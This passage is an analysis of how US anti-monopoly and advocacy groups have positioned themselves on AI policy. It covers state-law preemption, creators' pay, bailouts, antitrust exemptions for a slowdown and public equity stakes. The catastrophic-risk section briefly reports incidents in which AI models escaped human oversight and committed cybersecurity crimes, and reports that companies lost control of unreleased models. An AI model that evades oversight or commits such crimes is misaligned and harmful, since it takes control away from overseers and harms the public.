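The effort to preempt state AI laws resumed within three weeks. The White House plan included a provision that could deny federal funds to states because of their "AI regulatory climate", according to Demand Progress' *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025). Demand Progress and 142 other groups protested to Trump the same day, again without Open Markets or AI Now.

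In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. This time all five groups, along with more than 200 others, signed the protest, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). They warned of harms ranging from higher rents to biological weapons, a list broad enough to give almost anyone worried about AI a reason to sign. A letter from members of Congress, Matsui (2025), opposed both the defense-bill attempt and a planned executive order that would threaten states' funding. Trump later signed an order against state AI laws.

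An order can't do everything a statute can, and supporters of preemption kept pressing Congress. In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, urged Congress to adopt a temporary federal framework, partly to promote competition. The usual reasoning is that Google can afford the lawyers needed to follow fifty sets of state rules more easily than a start-up can. This argument is awkward for anti-monopoly groups because they often make similar ones.

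In June 2026, Demand Progress organized a letter opposing a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would freeze state AI laws for three years. According to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, the signers said that states had passed very few such laws and had deliberately kept them consistent. That answers the complaint about inconsistent state laws for now. But the previous November, many of the same groups had praised two-thirds of the states for considering AI laws, which will be harder to keep consistent as more of them pass. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

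After years of urging the FTC to act on AI, Open Markets came to treat the agency as an opponent as well as an ally. On August 3, 2026, Open Markets' media center asked the FTC to withdraw a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. According to the Open Markets Institute, the center argued that the FTC was using consumer protection law to undermine state safeguards, on a legal theory that exceeded the agency's powers. Seven weeks later, Open Markets asked the FTC to use its full powers against surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to decide what to charge each customer. The two requests are legally consistent, since an agency can enforce its own rules without overriding anyone else's.

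### Training data and creators' pay

One of the state laws at stake, in California, requires AI companies to disclose information about the data they use to train their models. This matters to creators because an author can't easily demand payment without knowing that a developer used their book. The Open Markets Institute joined an amicus brief (a filing by outsiders to a case) asking the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to uphold the law. A federal freeze could have made the law unenforceable, which helps explain why actors' and musicians' unions joined the letters against preemption.

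Open Markets' partners on copyright are often media organizations, unlike the competition and digital-rights campaigners who usually join its merger filings. In October 2026 its media center and dozens of international media organizations wrote to the Australian government in support of the country's creators. The government was reportedly considering an exemption that would let AI companies train models without the usual copyright obligations. The center warned that the change would weaken creators' power to negotiate payment and set a bad example for other countries. Open Markets usually works in Washington and Brussels, but AI companies could cite an Australian exemption when they ask for one elsewhere.

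Media partners also have a more direct interest in the result, since publishers stand to be paid if the campaign succeeds. Most groups that sign a letter about Microsoft and OpenAI would gain nothing from a breakup.

Payment for training data could also work against Open Markets' main goal. Google can afford to license a newspaper archive more easily than a start-up can, so a strict permission rule might protect the companies that Open Markets wants to weaken. In its March 2025 filing, Open Markets said that the government must not let law-breaking become a competitive advantage. This is a fair answer on behalf of creators, but it doesn't much help a small developer that wants to obey the law and can't pay. Open Markets does seem aware of the danger of new gatekeepers. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Reports & White Papers*, its joint paper with the Washington Monthly Institute,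 published in May 2026, dealt with the "promise and peril" of privately controlled markets for media content.

### Who should pay if the AI boom collapses?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry. Matthew Scherer, a senior fellow at Open Markets, took this as an early sign that the industry would ask for a bailout. He argued against one in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, which Open Markets published on May 13, 2026. That autumn Open Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, published *Brace for Impact*, a report on how weaknesses in the financial system could turn an AI crash into a wider crisis.

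A crash could spread through share prices. Scherer calculated that eight US technology companies made up 36% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in March 2026. The top eight made up 15% at the height of the dot-com bubble. Roughly 60% of Americans now own stock, up from 10% in 1929, so a fall would reach far more households than it did then.

Debt is the other route. Big Tech paid for the early boom largely out of profits but has increasingly borrowed to build data centers. *The AI bubble could burst*, a *Boston Globe* article Scherer co-wrote, cited an estimate that five technology giants owed $3 trillion, more than half of it off their balance sheets. If AI revenue falls short, the losses pass to lenders. Many lenders are private credit funds, which disclose little, so regulators may not know who is exposed until the losses occur. Workers could be exposed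 too, because Trump ordered regulators in August 2025 to make it easier for retirement accounts to invest in private funds.

In the May report, Scherer and a co-author proposed stronger safeguards for the financial system, more transparency and an advance commitment not to bail out AI companies. They also warned about a less obvious kind of rescue, in which regulators let a large company take over a failing one. In 2023, regulators allowed JPMorgan Chase, already the biggest US bank, to buy the collapsed First Republic. In an AI crash, Big Tech could buy struggling developers in the same way, with the government's encouragement. This concern connects to the campaign's work on merger control, because competition authorities are least likely to block a deal during a crisis.

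The size of the debt doesn't prove a financial crisis is coming. The *Boston Globe* article noted that the debt exceeded the subprime mortgage market (home loans to risky borrowers) at its 2007 peak. But many subprime borrowers could never have repaid their loans, while the largest technology companies have big profits from other businesses. Asad Ramzanali, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, set out two scenarios in Washington Monthly's *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026). In the milder one, the damage stays more or less within the AI sector.

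Scherer's low opinion of the technology is also out of date. The May report said that generative AI tends to break down on even moderately complex tasks, but leading models now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the claim that AI has little strategic or economic importance. It weakens the financial argument less, because a useful product can still earn too little to repay its makers' debts.

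In May, Scherer argued that the government could safely let technology companies fail because their collapse would not carry the same risk of contagion as a bank's. By the autumn, Open Markets was warning of the next financial crisis. Both can be true if the danger lies with the lenders, since the government could then protect households and the financial system while AI companies go bankrupt. But the more damage a crash might do, the harder it becomes for any government to keep an earlier promise to let those companies fail.

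Some allies apply the term "bailout" more broadly. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun, counting tax credits for data centers and the government's own adoption of AI as part of it. But it defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and much of this support is helping a growing industry grow faster. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), published on November 20, asked Democrats to rule out public money for a rescue under any circumstances.

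## Where do the allies diverge?

The five groups can differ in three ways. One may publicly reject another's proposal. They may have different priorities without opposing each other's work. Or a group's name may be missing from a letter, which alone does not show opposition. The firmest refusals described below come from Open Markets and are aimed at AI companies and politicians, not its allies.

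### Catastrophic risk

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals told Senate leaders that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signers included Public Citizen, Demand Progress Action, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, along with groups that work mainly on AI safety, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

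The signers cited a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations of advanced models. They also wanted states to stay free to go further than federal law, as Public Citizen and Demand Progress had already argued in the preemption fight. The letter contains no request about mergers, cloud computing or any other competition issue.

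Open Markets, AI Now and the American Economic Liberties Project did not sign. Other publications by Open Markets and AI Now are more revealing than their missing signatures.

The Open Markets Institute's AI program lists surveillance and manipulation, damage to journalism, lost jobs and the capture of public infrastructure as harms, but not loss of human control over AI. The difference in priorities is clearest on AI agents. The people who wrote to the Senate feared that makers would lose control of their agents, while the Open Markets Institute's report on agents is about how much power those makers could gain.

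The AI Now Institute has criticized the politics of AI safety. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, a chapter of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, argues that philanthropic and government interest in existential risk ended up strengthening the government's ties with the tech industry. Most safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry. Companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set testing standards at the US and British AI safety institutes.

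The stated disagreement is with how people have pursued AI safety, and it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. It applies poorly to the September letter, whose signers rejected voluntary commitments for much the same reason. AI Now could probably have endorsed most of the letter's demands without contradicting its own report, though perhaps not the sentence about existential risk.

### Should rivals be allowed to slow down together?

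In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown of AI development and for an exemption from the usual rules against competitors working together. He warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably.

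The companies want permission because a slowdown probably requires an agreement. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each might prefer to wait, but only if the others wait too. But cartels also agree to hold back their products, and good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, rejecting their argument that price competition endangered public safety.

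The best case for an exemption depends as much on the fear of prosecution as on the law itself. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. An article in Lawfare makes a similar argument and suggests a safe harbor, a legal guarantee that certain kinds of cooperation won't be punished. One possible model is the existing exemption that lets companies share cybersecurity information.

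That model suits sharing test results better than it suits a slowdown. Companies that warn each other about a hacker still compete on everything they sell. If they agree on when to release their next models, they stop competing on timing, which their customers care about a great deal.

There are also options short of a broad exemption. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. Competition authorities could instead explain what the law already allows. According to a Mercatus Center filing, the FTC and the Justice Department had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to issue new guidance. Lawyers still disagreed in November about whether guidance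 would be enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can already distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion.

Speaking personally on September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from newcomers, and that an exemption would then let those companies stop competing with each other. The Trump administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

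But sincere companies would probably make the same two requests. A slowdown among a few leading developers would achieve little if another company could overtake them, so they would want rules that bind everyone. The two requests are a good reason to look closely at the terms of an exemption, but they are weak evidence of the companies' motives.

Open Markets' Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao were as suspicious as Ferguson. On October 7, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also proposed a way to structure AI safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

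Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action took no position on an exemption in the September letter, which they signed within days of Amodei's proposal. Their main demand, that the government rather than AI companies set safety standards, is in tension with a slowdown that the companies run themselves. But it doesn't show that they oppose an exemption, since Congress could grant one and also impose binding standards. Hanley and Rao's article doesn't commit AI Now or the American Economic Liberties Project to a position either.

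The dispute is awkward for anti-monopoly campaigners because Amodei blamed commercial competition for making AI more dangerous. Even some of his critics agree. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that a race for market share and investors' money was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself. It also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

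If competition is part of the danger, giving more developers equal access to computing power, as Open Markets wants, could add to it by creating more competitors. Open Markets could reply that the same safety rules should bind all developers, however many there are. But such rules would require the kind of regulation that Public Citizen and Demand Progress asked the Senate for, and that Ferguson suspects of protecting incumbents.

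### Should the government own a share of the AI industry?

Open Markets has also rejected proposals for the government to take equity stakes in AI companies, calling the idea "fundamentally unworkable" (Open Markets Institute, *The Corner Newsletter*, November 17, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the boldest version, a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity into a public fund worth $7 trillion. Newer companies would have to pay once their annual AI sales reached $200 million, according to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). OpenAI has proposed giving the US government only 5% of the company, and its CEO, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies follow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Altman said this would give Americans more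 of AI's gains, though it might also help OpenAI gain support in government.

Public equity has supporters in both parties. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) found an unusual overlap between Trump's camp and progressive Democrats. Public equity also has critics on both sides. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, published in The Nation, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reported that Never Trump Republicans had called the administration's stakes in private companies socialism, while the left-wing economist Robert Reich had compared them to Nazism. Wilkins and Tucker argued that such critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Elizabeth Wilkins was a senior aide to Lina Khan at the FTC, so people who agree about monopoly can evidently disagree about public equity.

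One serious problem is that shareholders gain when a company grows. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia. If its value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public's shares would double in value too, and the fund's managers would probably support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, but this does not seem to have made those companies greener.

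The same incentive could weaken competition policy. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money if a start-up took OpenAI's customers, and it might hesitate to break up a company if that would lower the share price. It would also find it harder to refuse a bailout. Sanders's threshold of $200 million in sales is also low for this industry, so a challenger could have to give up half its equity while it still needed investors' money to catch up.

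This doesn't rule out other forms of public ownership, and Open Markets itself asked the government in March 2025 to build public computing capacity. Researchers and small companies could use a public data center instead of Amazon, but if the government owned shares in Amazon, it would have a reason to want the company to prosper.

Open Markets has stated that it disagrees with Sanders and OpenAI on equity stakes. Its newsletter does not represent the views of the other four groups, and the People's AI Action Plan does not settle the question.

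### Data centers

People who agree that Big Tech has too much power may still disagree about whether to build more data centers. Some mainly want different owners or stricter rules, while others want fewer data centers.

Open Markets is mostly concerned with how the industry works. Its AI program aims to turn the political debate about data centers into one about "the stability and resilience of this essential industry". Governments usually try to keep an essential industry running, so this aim is hard to reconcile with a general halt to construction, but it could be compatible with limits on construction. Many US states already require power companies to show that a new plant is needed before they build it, and a regulator that treated cloud computing as a utility could require the same of companies building data centers.

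The AI Now Institute's data center proposals also cover ownership and reach further into the energy industry. The institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring Big Tech from owning energy companies and data centers, and private equity firms from owning power companies. Chip designers might also have to stop investing in AI developers. AI Now also wants closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and "bright-line" rules that prohibit specified conduct without waiting for harm to occur.

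This is close to Open Markets' own program of structural separation. Although it concerns ownership, it might also slow construction, because someone else would have to find the money that Google and Amazon now spend on data centers. But supporting a rule about who may own data centers doesn't imply supporting a decision not to build them.

The People's AI Action Plan doesn't settle the question either, because one signer could pursue the plan's environmental aims by attaching conditions to new data centers and another by trying to stop them. The published proposals of Open Markets and AI Now differ in their priorities. Open Markets stresses a reliable cloud industry, while AI Now stresses how far Big Tech's ownership should extend.

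### Is monopoly the root of the problem?

When AI enters a new industry, Open Markets tends to ask who will control it. Its report *Right of Way* warns that robotaxi monopolies could threaten public transit, local democracy and people's freedom to move, and calls for breaking up Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Google Maps.

AI Now's *Artificial Power* shares much of this diagnosis but does not treat more competition as enough. It also calls for workers to organize and, like the People's AI Action Plan, for outright limits on the most harmful uses of AI.

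Employee-monitoring software shows why the difference matters. The employer is the customer, so more competition among sellers would probably make the software cheaper and better at monitoring. The workers don't choose the software and may not be able to refuse it. Competition helps customers who can switch sellers, but many of the people AI affects aren't customers.

Besides competition, Open Markets wants transparency, liability and utility rules. Liability rules could let an injured person sue regardless of how many sellers the market had, and utility rules would protect customers even where a monopoly remained. Open Markets therefore differs from AI Now mostly in its priorities. It starts with the structure of the industry, while AI Now gives more weight to whether a technology should be used at all.

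Some critics think both groups have misread the market. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* repeats the center's argument that the industry is competitive and adds that Anthropic appears to have an edge among business customers.

Open Markets has partly adjusted to this. In its AI program, it now names Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as the powerful corporations leading the change, but the arrival of two more powerful companies does not make the industry competitive.

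The rise of Anthropic and OpenAI strengthens the argument for rules that go beyond competition. The incidents that alarmed Public Citizen and Demand Progress in 2026 occurred while several leading developers were competing with one another, so adding more competitors is unlikely to prevent another incident.
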